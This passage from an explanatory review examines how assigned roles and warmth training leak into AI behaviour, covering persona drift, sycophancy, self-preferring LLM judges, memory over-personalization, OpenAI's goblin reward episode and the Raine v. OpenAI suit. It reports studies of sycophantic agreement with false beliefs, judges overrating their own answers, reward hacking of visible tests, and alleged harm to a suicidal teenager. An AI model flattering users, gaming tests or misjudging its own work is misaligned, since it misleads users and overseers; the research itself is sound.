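A tutor may be easier to correct than a simulated customer, because the tutor doesn't have to be neutral and a marking scheme already specifies what should decide the grade. These results suggest that "award two marks for each argument supported by a source" would protect the grade better than "do not let the earlier conversation influence you". However, Ren and colleagues tested neither instruction, and they studied personal traits rather than relational roles.

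A trait can also affect output that has no recognisable connection to it. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) told two small models to love a certain animal or feel a certain emotion, then had them continue lists of numbers, symbols or code. A model told to love slugs wrote 8 as the second digit of a number slightly too often. When Kim and Choi banned that, 3 became too common as the third digit. Banning the first deviation produced a new one in 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and format, but in none of 24 runs with neutral prompts.

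Kim and Choi needed more than 24,000 answers per instruction to find these deviations, so no user would notice them. But they suggest that if a company forbade its companion to use endearments while grading, the companion role might still influence the grade.

### Assigned identities and the weighing of evidence

An identity may affect how a model judges evidence, as well as its tastes. *Motivated reasoning* is people's tendency to judge evidence more favourably when it supports a conclusion they want or one that suits their group. A model given the identity of a party activist could imitate this without wanting anything. To detect it, an experimenter would show the model the same figures under two sets of labels, only one of which makes the correct conclusion suit the activist. Motivated reasoning would produce more errors when the correct conclusion does not suit the activist.

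An overall drop in accuracy is weaker evidence, because the identity may make the model worse at everything. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), an early study of assigned identities, found that models playing a physically disabled person scored 33% lower on average on reasoning tests than the same models playing an able-bodied person. Mistaken assumptions about the disabled persona appeared in 96% of the sets of questions.

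A physical disability has no bearing on how well someone can answer those questions, so this is a clear case of an irrelevant identity distorting a judgement. The likely explanation is that the models imitated a prejudice in their training text about what disabled people can do. This isn't motivated reasoning, since a disabled person has no reason to prefer wrong answers. The models date from 2023, and the size of the effect may be different in current ones.

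Otzipka and Volbert found a bias that affected which evidence people stressed but not their verdict. A test that recorded only a model's final answer would miss this kind of bias. For example, if the student asks whether to appeal her grade, an adviser with the identity of a student advocate might reach the same verdict as a neutral one but leave out the reasons against appealing.

Assigned personalities also affect *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 small and medium-sized models personas that differed in agreeableness. In nine of the models, more agreeable personas were more sycophantic. The correlation was very strong in Llama 3.1 8B (0.87), but in gpt-oss-20b more agreeable personas tended to be less sycophantic (−0.48). Qwen 3 0.6B was sycophantic every time, whatever its persona.

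The nine models may only have been following instructions, since an agreeable character would agree. Whether their agreement counts as leakage depends on what the user asked for. A novelist who asks how a people-pleaser would respond to a false claim should get agreement, but a student who asks her agreeable tutor whether a date in her essay is right wants an accurate answer.

### Warmth and accuracy

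Companies can also train a model to be agreeable. One model can work well as both a warm companion and an accurate adviser only if warmth does not reduce accuracy. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tests whether it does in five models, from Llama 8B to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, and told it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten replies. They tested the original and warm versions on questions with checkable answers about trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories.

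The warm models had higher error rates on all four tests, by 4.9 percentage points on trivia and up to 8.6 on medicine. Ibrahim and colleagues also added statements about the user's feelings, relationship with the model or wrong beliefs. In one example, the user said they felt down about everything lately and thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected the belief, while the warm one offered sympathy and agreed.

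| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The article's summary gives an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points, which is higher than the average for any of the four tests, so that range presumably describes particular models and conditions. The average increase still matters, because the original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the test, and warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 60% in relative terms.

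Sadness widened the gap, while anger and happiness did not change it significantly. This is the closest result so far to the student's situation. A warm model would be more likely to get a medical fact or a historical date wrong because she mentioned her distress, even though it has no bearing on either.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm models showed no general loss of ability on broad tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so the training had not simply weakened their safeguards.

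Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the new text. As their most important control, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations, but with replies that GPT-4o had rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these "cold" models ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the originals. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions.

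Prompting a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than training it to be warm. But when the user stated a wrong belief, prompting still lowered accuracy by up to 14 points in Qwen 32B and 12 points in Llama 70B. A company that prompts its tutor to be kind, without retraining it, may therefore still make it less accurate.

### Is warmth to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that much of this damage comes from the conversations used for training, not from their tone. They built a larger version of the training set, with 15,870 conversations from the same public source. They then trained two versions of each of three small models, one on the original replies and one on warm rewrites of them. The table gives the average change in accuracy across the three models.

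| Test | Training on original replies | Training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| Trivia | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| Medicine | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |

The training itself lowered performance on these tests, and warmth lowered it almost no further. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to a mismatch between long, varied conversations and short factual questions.

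This result may not contradict the cold models, which trained on similar conversations without much damage, because the two controls differ. Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite both the warm and the cold replies, whereas the control in the rebuttal used old ChatGPT replies unchanged. A concise style might also improve accuracy by itself, and so hide some damage from the training. Llama 70B became more accurate after cold training, which fits that possibility. The rebuttal also used models with about 8 billion weights, the only size at which Ibrahim and colleagues saw a loss of general knowledge.

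We therefore can't tell from the cold control how much of the loss relative to the original model comes from warmth. To test whether roles stay separate, we need to compare the warm and cold versions with each other. If a company trains one version of a model to be warm and another to be brisk, using replies that contain the same facts, both should get the same questions right. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the warm and cold versions did not get the same questions right. The comparison is less controlled for GPT-4o, because its two versions needed different training settings.

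The rebuttal itself contains evidence that tone matters. In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues trained the models on 4,803 examples chosen to match the tests. One version was warm throughout. The other, which they call adaptive, was direct about mathematics, firm when a user sought agreement, professional about medicine and warm only in emotional support. Most of the earlier losses disappeared with both versions. But after training on the uniformly warm version, all three models became less honest on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs.

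| Honesty score, from 0 to 1 | Before training | Warm throughout | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The test has only 125 questions, and scores on it also moved erratically in the first experiment. For example, training on the original replies doubled Qwen's score but cut DeepSeek's by more than a third. Still, with the same user prompts, the warm version was less honest than the adaptive one in every model.

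Shi and colleagues also added emotional remarks to factual questions, as when a student stuck on a problem writes that she feels stupid. Unlike Ibrahim and colleagues, they found that emotion often helped. It improved honesty in all six combinations of model and training tested, and made the models slightly less sycophantic. But medical reasoning got worse in five of the six. The untrained Llama model's score fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed an upset user to a crisis service instead of answering the medical question.

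### Can a model be kind and right?

Instructions can reduce the conflict considerably. *FIGS* (2026) compared prompts on four recent models. One neutral-toned prompt contained rules for holding a position under pressure and drawing proportionate conclusions. Another kept those rules and added proportionate warmth and guidance on acknowledging what the user had disclosed. The table shows how often each model was sycophantic under its ordinary prompt and under the warm prompt with rules.

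| Model | Ordinary prompt | Warm prompt with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |

The neutral prompt made the models worse at acknowledging users' feelings appropriately, with failure rates of 8.2% to 41.8%, while the warm prompt did not. However, the neutral prompt reduced sycophancy by 5 to 18 points more than the warm prompt did, even though both contained the same rules about standing firm. A deliberate attempt to remove the trade-off therefore left some of it in place.

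Training may also be able to separate warmth from compliance. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that generic warmth training causes harm because the directions for warmth and compliance overlap in a model's activations, so a push toward warmth also makes the model more compliant. The paper's method, which uses disagreeable personas during fine-tuning, made the models both safer and warmer. Overlap explains only part of this result, since the two directions overlapped strongly in Llama 3.1 8B but very little in Mistral and Qwen, even before the training.

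### Judging one's own work

Suppose the model had helped the student write her essay earlier in the evening. A human teacher who had done that would be marking partly their own work. Companies put models in a similar position whenever they use one as a *judge* to score or compare answers that may include its own. A judge's tendency to favour its own output is called *self-preference*.

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that models that were better at recognising their own news summaries also tended to prefer them more strongly. But a model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. A strong model that always chooses its own answers over a weak model's could be right every time.

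To remove this confound, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's score for its own answer with a "gold" score representing the answer's actual quality. If the judge gives its answer 8 and the gold score is 7, the self-preference is 1. This shows whether the judge overrates its own work, but not why, because a judge that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it.

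Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model. For a judge J, another model K and a better reference answer R, they calculated

Δ = P(J prefers its own answer to R) − P(J prefers K's answer to R).

If a judge chooses its own wrong answer over the correct one 50% of the time, and another model's wrong answer 45% of the time, only 5 points depend on who wrote the answer. The other 45 reflect poor judgement, so the 50% rate alone would overstate the judge's bias towards its own answers.

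Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to 37,448 comparisons, using 16 models and repeating the methods of four earlier studies. Only 10.4% of the self-preference they measured exceeded the baseline. About half the individual results lost statistical significance. The table shows how much the outcome varied.

| Judge and task | Probability of choosing its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
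|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |

GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's inferior summary on one of the two sets of news articles that Panickssery and colleagues had used. But models' bias towards their own answers remained in some cases, and it tended to be stronger in larger models. Two answers that are both worse than the reference may also differ in quality, and for open-ended tasks Roytburg and colleagues relied on other models to decide which answer was better.

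Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, studied 20 models and found that more capable ones did not show less self-preference and could show more, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). Reasoning doesn't reliably reduce self-preference either. When Roytburg and colleagues had judges reason step by step before a verdict, self-preference fell in some cases but rose in Qwen models.

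Hiding the author is more promising. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written text, so that the judges couldn't identify the author by style. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared, and a slight preference for others' selections remained after adjustment for quality and each judge's strictness. Chae and colleagues then labelled selections of equal quality as the judge's own or as another's. The judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another's, even when the label was false.

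This suggests that the student could get a fairer judgement by pasting the finished essay into a fresh chat without saying who wrote it. That would remove the assistant label, which the model's sentences carry in the chat where it helped write the essay. The model might still favour its own style, since *Beyond the Surface* found that the style of a text influences self-preference, so a different model would be a safer judge.

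Poor judgement is a reason for caution even without self-preference. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The test measured the quality of the models' work, not their judgement of it. But Roytburg and colleagues' findings suggest that a model that did a task badly may fail to recognise better work, whoever produced it. Its approval of its own report would then be weak evidence that the report is good.

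### Conflicts of interest without an interest

Rules about human conflicts of interest are based on motive. For example, one can guess which way a forensic expert might lean from who is paying. Nobody could have predicted the effect of risk on phone cases this way, because nobody gains from a tangerine case. A language model can learn to associate almost any two traits, so testers have to measure a role's influence rather than infer it from who benefits.

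Other effects are more like human partiality. The warm models agreed with sad users much as a person might tell a struggling friend a white lie. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. People often put kindness before honesty in the conversations that models learn from, and people who rate models' answers during training may reward warmth over correctness. A model could therefore show the effects of human motives without having them, so its lack of fatigue and affection does not make its grades impartial.

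The figures don't allow a direct comparison of bias in models and people. In the nine models that *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* found to be affected, agreeableness had an average effect of d = 0.76, close to the largest effect that being hired by one side had on the forensic experts (0.85). But each effect is measured relative to the variation within its own group, which was artificial personas in one case and experienced professionals in the other.

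A court can also consult several experts, whose leanings may offset one another, whereas asking the same model many times removes random variation but not a tendency that every run shares. In Ren and colleagues' constructed situations, the unwanted shifts left an average bias of 0.22 to 0.46 in one direction across questions instead of cancelling out. However, a tester can rerun the model without the role to see what it would have decided, which a court cannot do with an expert who already knows who hired them.

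## Assistants that tutor, advise and keep company at once

In an experiment, the researcher decides when a model changes roles, but in a product the user decides, usually without announcing it. For example, a student working on an essay with an AI tutor might mention a divorce, get a kind reply like one from a companion, and ask about her essay again an hour later.

People mix roles this way whatever a company designed its product for. In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT, which OpenAI presents mainly as a practical tool, and 101 users of Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion. They also interviewed 30 heavy users of the two products. Some people confided in ChatGPT, and some used Replika as a writing assistant. They cite earlier studies in which about a fifth of ChatGPT users treated it as a social or emotional companion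 and about a tenth of Replika users turned to it for practical help.

Everyone in the survey had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month, so the results are little evidence about casual users. But heavy users are the most likely to combine roles. Manoli and colleagues list both the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and the "reset" button among its attractions, although the two conflict.

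Many participants formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities. Users carry attachment and trust from one role into the next, but the optimistic argument covers only what the model carries over. A student who has confided in a chatbot for months may trust its advice about universities more than she would trust the same advice from a stranger.

People may be less willing to accept the same agent everywhere when a task requires expertise. In *Re-Embodiment and Co-Embodiment* (2019), Luria and colleagues had people act out scenes with robots and voice assistants whose "social presence" could move from one device to another. Participants were generally comfortable with this, but had concerns about situations requiring expertise or concentration. The study predates today's chatbots, and its agents switched between bodies rather than between roles such as tutor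 and friend.

### Which norms apply

Earp and colleagues offer a way to describe what users might expect. They distinguish four forms of cooperation. In their account, every kind of human relationship has *relational norms*, which require some of these forms and discourage others.

| Form of cooperation | What it involves | A relationship that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Helping someone because they need it, without expecting repayment | Close friends |
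| Transaction | Exchanging benefits and keeping track of who owes what | Customer and seller |
| Hierarchy | Giving and following directions under legitimate authority | Boss and employee |
| Mating | Forming sexual or romantic bonds | Romantic partners |

Most relationships combine several of these norms. A teacher owes a student care but also has authority over her. Friends owe each other care and tend to avoid keeping track of favours. In samples of Americans, these norms predicted moral judgements about behaviour in different relationships better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did.

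The same reply can be right in one role and wrong in another. Earp and colleagues imagine a user who tells a chatbot that they are lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot says that it can't discuss the user's personal life and suggests looking for help elsewhere. This reply would look like a malfunction in a mental health screening service but might look like a sensible limit in a maths tutor.

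If one assistant is both tutor and companion, the user cannot know whether to expect a tutor's reply or a companion's. The confusion also affects how the user behaves. A student may wonder whether she can ignore her tutor's instructions now that it is also her friend, or whether she owes a companion the truth about who wrote her essay.

Earp and colleagues suggest that one solution to conflicts between care and authority is to let competent users authorise the system in advance to overrule them, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. For example, a student could agree that her AI tutor should not give her the answers, even if she later begs for them.

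The framework describes what people expect of one another, but Earp and colleagues say it does not establish which expectations are right. How far people will apply these norms to machines is also an open empirical question. The attachments Manoli and colleagues found suggest that some users apply the norm of care even though they believe the system cannot care about them.

### The company's side of the relationship

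Earp and colleagues compare the relationship between user, system and provider to hiring a nanny. The parents pay the nanny, and the nanny looks after the child without asking the child for anything in return. Care and payment can coexist because they connect different people. But parents who had to let a nanny go would prepare the child for it, and the nanny might have grown fond of the child too. An AI provider has no built-in reason to prepare a user for losing the model, and the model has no fondness for the user.

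This matters because a provider can change a role for every user at once. After an update, Replika stopped responding to sexual advances, and some users reported distress. In the table's terms, the company had withdrawn the mating norm and left the care norm. OpenAI had a similar problem in August 2025 when it retired GPT-4o. According to Manoli and colleagues, user complaints led the company to restore the model temporarily and to try to make its successor, GPT-5, "warmer and friendlier".

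Replika's change may have been well meant and OpenAI was responding to its customers, so these cases do not show that the companies exploited anyone. An assistant funded by advertising would have a clearer conflict of interest. Users might take its recommendation as a friend's advice when it was partly a sales pitch, so Earp and colleagues want providers to disclose how they make money.

Users may feel hurt or unsettled if an AI companion keeps reminding them that its care depends on a company's decisions. Without those reminders, they may reveal more to it. People who run an open model on their own computer are largely free of the provider's control, but most users do not do this.

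Earp and colleagues propose that a system with several roles have a clearly defined primary role and limited secondary functions. A tutor would mainly teach. It could offer some emotional support, but not become so much of a friend that it interfered with teaching. They see particularly strong reasons for such limits with children. The system would restate its limits when a user tried to go beyond them, and the provider would regularly survey users about what role they thought it had.

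The proposal would not prevent every effect on a user's other relationships. A child who finds more compassion in a well-behaved tutor than in her parents may come to see her parents differently. Earp and colleagues also do not test whether a model can keep to a primary role when a user wants something else.

### Given and enacted roles

When a company writes "you are a tutor" in a system prompt, it only assigns the model a role. *AROMA* calls this the *prescribed role* and, borrowing from sociology, distinguishes it from the *enacted role*, which is what the system actually does. Its example is Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association deployed in 2023 to support people with eating disorders. Tessa acted as a weight-loss coach by telling some users to restrict calories and monitor their weight, and it eventually went offline.

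*AROMA* describes the roles a supporter enacts without relying on labels such as "therapist" or "friend". It classifies each of the supporter's turns by the type of response (asking, repeating back, acknowledging or advising) and by whether the support concerns feelings or practical action. These combine into eight *role states*. For example, a question about someone's feelings is "Exploring", and advice to go over a supervisor's head is "Directing".

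The data consist of 7,515 conversations from 13 datasets in English, Chinese and Japanese. They cover counselling, peer support and motivational interviewing, a method of helping people find their own reasons to change. Some are between two people, some between a person and an AI, and some between two AIs. Two researchers developed the coding rules, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 applied them to all the conversations.

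Human supporters behaved differently in different settings. Counsellors spent about half their turns exploring, while peer supporters most often affirmed the other person. AI supporters relied heavily on exploring and did much less of almost everything else. After adjustment for the setting and other factors, the *odds ratio* for reflecting a person's words back was 0.09, meaning that if human supporters reflected as often as they explored, AI supporters would reflect about once for every 11 times they explored. The ratio for affirming was 0.33.

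AI supporters also changed role states less often. The state changed between 62% of consecutive turns in conversations between people, 36% in those between a person and an AI, and 52% in those between two AIs. The 36% figure may partly describe human counsellors, because *AROMA* counts one large Chinese dataset as human–AI even though its counsellors were human and a language model had rewritten the clients' lines.

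This rigidity is compatible with the evidence on persona drift because the two findings concern different things. Role states are moves within a supportive conversation, such as asking, acknowledging and advising, which both a tutor and a friend may make. A model could repeat the same move for an hour while its relationship with the user changes. For example, a maths tutor that answers every mention of home with another question about the student's feelings is acting as a confidant, regardless of its system prompt.

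*AROMA* also describes a way to bring the enacted role closer to a chosen pattern. Before each turn, software picks the AI's next role state based on its previous state and the stage of the conversation, using probabilities found in human conversations, and adds a matching instruction. In 270 simulated conversations, split between this method and two kinds of ordinary prompt, the method brought the mix of role states 70% to 85% closer to the human mix than a plain system prompt did. The effect weakened in later turns. The measure favours the method, because the researchers scored it against the same pattern the software was steering toward. Nobody has tested whether people find the resulting support better.

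### When a student wants a confidant

*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested a boundary much like the one Earp and colleagues propose. The system prompt told a model to act as a tutor and follow four principles, one of which was to stay within its teaching role. The tutor could briefly acknowledge a student's feelings, but then had to return to the lesson. It was told not to become "an emotional confidant", give life advice unrelated to learning, or let the student treat it as a friend.

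The method adapts *fuzzing*, in which programmers feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to find those that make it fail. Here the inputs come from simulated users. A language model invents a plausible person whose needs conflict with one of the four principles, such as a student who wants to keep talking about a family quarrel. A second call to the same model plays the person, and a third call checks that each message sounds like a real user's. The tutor replies, and a judge scores every reply against all four principles. The simulated user never receives the scores, but they guide the choice of later scenarios.

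To avoid testing the same kind of user repeatedly, the software keeps a grid of what users want, how they try to get it and which principle is under pressure. Each dimension has four options, so the grid has 64 cells. Ghate and colleagues tested five roles, including a financial adviser and a job interviewer, and ran 240 conversations of up to eight turns for each combination of role and model.

The table shows the share of conversations with a clear breach of a principle. The figures in brackets also include partial violations.

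| Principle | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor stays within the teaching role | 20.8% (27.9%) | 0.5% (2.5%) | 0.5% (32.5%) |
| Financial adviser stays within the advisory role | 2.8% (10.4%) | 2.3% (6.0%) | 0.0% (0.5%) |
| Interviewer does not become a coach or friend | 44.5% (97.1%) | 9.4% (71.5%) | 5.5% (73.0%) |
| Tutor does not give away the answer | 83.6% (88.9%) | 27.8% (45.5%) | 40.8% (58.6%) |

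Gemma almost never slipped from tutor to confidant, which is good evidence that a written boundary can hold in a short conversation. Qwen did so in about a fifth of conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely breached the boundary clearly but often did so partially, which could mean offering "a few sentences of empathy" before returning to the lesson. Full marks required keeping the empathy to one or two sentences. Many people would not call a third sentence a failure, so the rate of partial breaches partly reflects how strict the rule was.

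The principle also makes no explicit exception for a student who says she is thinking of killing herself. A real product would need one, and its designers would have to decide how the tutor should recognise when it applies.

The models mixed judging with coaching much more than they mixed teaching with comforting. When acting as interviewers, all three drifted toward helping the candidate in most conversations. The tutor's most common failure was solving the problem for the student, which is what a helpful assistant does by default. Ghate and colleagues suggest that a role is weakest where it conflicts with habits a model acquired in training. When playing a fantasy villain, Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly broke character in 73% of conversations, while the other two models clearly violated the rule to respect a player's safety signals in about 60%.

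The software looks for users who cause failures and then produces variations on them, which raises these percentages, so they are not estimates of how often tutors fail in ordinary use. But the figures apparently cover all of a tutor's conversations, including those in which the student wanted answers rather than comfort. The failure rate could be higher among students who were looking for a confidant.

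Qwen's tutor often repeated its failures, clearly breaching the principle in 64% of 101 variations on scenarios where it had already done so under pressure. The judge, GPT-5-mini, agreed with human raters on clear breaches in 86.8% of its ratings of tutors. But the conversations had only eight turns, and a student may talk to the same chatbot for months.

### Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court over the death of their son Adam, who had killed himself that April at 16. Their complaint alleges that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in the autumn of 2024 and that it became his closest confidant over the following months. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about methods of suicide.

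OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 reply to the court, arguing that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said that he had violated its terms of use, including by getting around its safeguards. The complaint and the reply are the two sides' accounts, not court findings.

OpenAI said separately, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which it published on the day the Raines sued, that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. This is consistent with the laboratory evidence on drift, but OpenAI was describing ChatGPT in general and did not say that this happened in Adam's conversations.

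If the parents' account is right, the homework helper would have become a confidant through the conversations themselves, without anyone telling it to. In their complaint, the parents also blame the product's design, including a memory feature that carried personal details from one conversation to the next.

### Memory across roles

A fresh chat removes the earlier role from the context, but memory software can put some of it back. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, describe the usual arrangement as

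I = S + M + q,

where the input *I* consists of the system prompt *S*, the stored memories *M* and the user's request *q*, one after another. The memories are often a plain list of facts and preferences that the software has extracted from earlier chats. When the student opens a new chat to have her essay graded, the model may therefore process the line "User's parents are getting divorced" before it processes the essay. In the test for separation, this line is the exposure *o*.

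A model's memory can cause harm by revealing a fact to someone who should not have it, or by distorting an answer that only the user sees. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, which helps explain the first kind of harm, holds that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting where it was shared. For example, a patient who tells her doctor about an illness has not agreed to let her landlord know about it.

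*CIMemories* (2025), a benchmark by Mireshghallah and colleagues, applies this idea to chatbots. *Privacy Collapse* (2026), which uses the benchmark, explains that a model receives stored details about an invented person and a task such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. The benchmark specifies which details would be inappropriate to share for each task. Medical history, for example, does not belong in a loan application. Testers measure how often the model includes inappropriate details. Because what is inappropriate depends on the task, a model can't pass simply by always withholding certain facts.

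*PersistBench* (2026) measures the second kind of harm. In 200 of its test cases, the stored memories come from parts of the user's life unrelated to the request, and a judge decides whether they inappropriately influenced the reply. Another 200 test whether a stored belief makes the model agree with the user at the expense of the truth. The final 100 each contain at least one memory the model should use, so a model that ignored all its memories would fail them.

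Hannoon and colleagues ran these tests on seven models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. With the usual plain list of memories, irrelevant ones affected the reply in 56.2% of cases on average, and in 80% for Qwen3-235B. The cases were designed to expose failures, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower.

### Separate memories

An obvious remedy is to keep memories from different parts of life apart. Hannoon and colleagues tried a mild version in which a language model sorted the memories under headings such as health, education and finance. In one variant the headings were fixed, and in another the sorting model could add its own. The model answering the request still received all the memories, unchanged. They also tried a stricter method that passed on only memories similar enough in meaning to the request.

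| How the model received its memories | Change in irrelevant influence | Failures to use a relevant memory |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | – | 23.3% |
| Eleven fixed headings | −5.7 points | 24.4% |
| Headings that the sorting model could add to | −8.8 points | 20.7% |
| Only memories similar to the request | −31.8 points | 71.3% |

Headings helped a little, with almost no downside. Flexible headings reduced irrelevant influence in every model, and instructions about how to use memories reduced it slightly further. But the model can still draw on whatever is under a heading. Filtering worked much better because it removes text from the context altogether. It also removed so many useful memories that the model usually failed when it needed one.

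None of these methods did much to reduce the influence of stored beliefs. The models went along with the user's belief in 96.5% of the relevant cases with a plain list, and in about 95% with headings. A conviction that the student mentioned to her companion could therefore affect what her adviser tells her weeks later, even if the software files it under a heading.

A company could go further and give each role its own memory store, so that the tutor never receives the companion's notes. Replika already lets users create several characters and have a different relationship with each. Complete separation would keep other roles' notes out of the context as well as a fresh chat without memory does. Hannoon and colleagues did not test this, but their results suggest it would have trouble with memories that are ambiguous or belong to more than one part of life, because sorting failed on those.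 A note that the student has dyslexia might be filed under health, even though her tutor needs it. A note that she has talked about suicide should probably reach every role.

Somebody therefore has to decide which facts may pass from one role to another. Earp and colleagues suggest letting users choose how far a system combines its roles, so they could make some of these decisions themselves. But keeping a tutor and companion apart this way separates only what the model receives. The company still holds both sets of notes, and providers differ in whether they use people's conversations to improve their models.

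## How training in one role changes behaviour in others

Separate memory stores keep the companion's notes away from the tutor, but both roles use the same weights, so training for one role can change behaviour in the other. In the clearest public example, which was fairly harmless, ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins between late 2025 and spring 2026.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

ChatGPT used to offer a personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to the training of this personality. OpenAI used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes many answers, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded kinds of answer more likely. One reward was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. When OpenAI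 later compared answers to the same problems, it found that this reward tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, and most of the goblins stayed there. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. The average Nerdy response therefore had

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

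times as many mentions as the average response elsewhere. But a third of the mentions came from outside Nerdy.

Some of those mentions would have occurred anyway, since people do ask about goblins. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they rose from 2 to 20 per 100 answers with the prompt and from 2 to 20 per 10,000 without it. Goblins would still be a hundred times as common with the prompt, but users without it would see ten times as many as before.

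Reinforcement learning made the model mention goblins more often. OpenAI then used some of the model's answers as examples for later fine-tuning, which created a feedback loop and made the model still more likely to mention them. The fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5, contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

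OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. The model never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, so the habit continued without the role. OpenAI therefore instructed Codex, its coding program, not to talk about such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

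OpenAI does not report how much of the spread came from the reward and how much from the reused data. The case also involves only one personality, so it can't show whether a habit learned in a different role would have spread as far. To find out, researchers have to train the same habit under many roles and compare how far it spreads.

### Measuring how far a habit spreads

Zhao, Wu and colleagues ran this experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026). They hypothesise that a model's default persona influences its behaviour in every role, and that each role also has a local persona. New behaviour should therefore spread to other roles if training changes the default persona, but stay in the trained role if training changes only that role's local persona.

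A preliminary test illustrates the default persona's influence. Researchers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, without a system prompt, to accept harmful requests, and its acceptance rate rose from 0% to 100%. When they added a system prompt telling it to refuse such requests, the fine-tuned model still accepted 26.2% of them, whereas the original model accepted none.

For the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B separately on every combination of four behaviours and 15 system prompts, which produced 120 models. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, keeping mathematical reasoning short, sycophancy about a user's answer to an arithmetic problem, and *reward hacking*, which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", roles such as a counsellor, a secretary and an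 amnesiac, and a string of random characters.

They then tested each model under its training prompt and under other prompts. The *narrowness* of a habit trained under prompt *s* is

Δ(s) = B(s; s) − (1/n) · Σ B(o; s).

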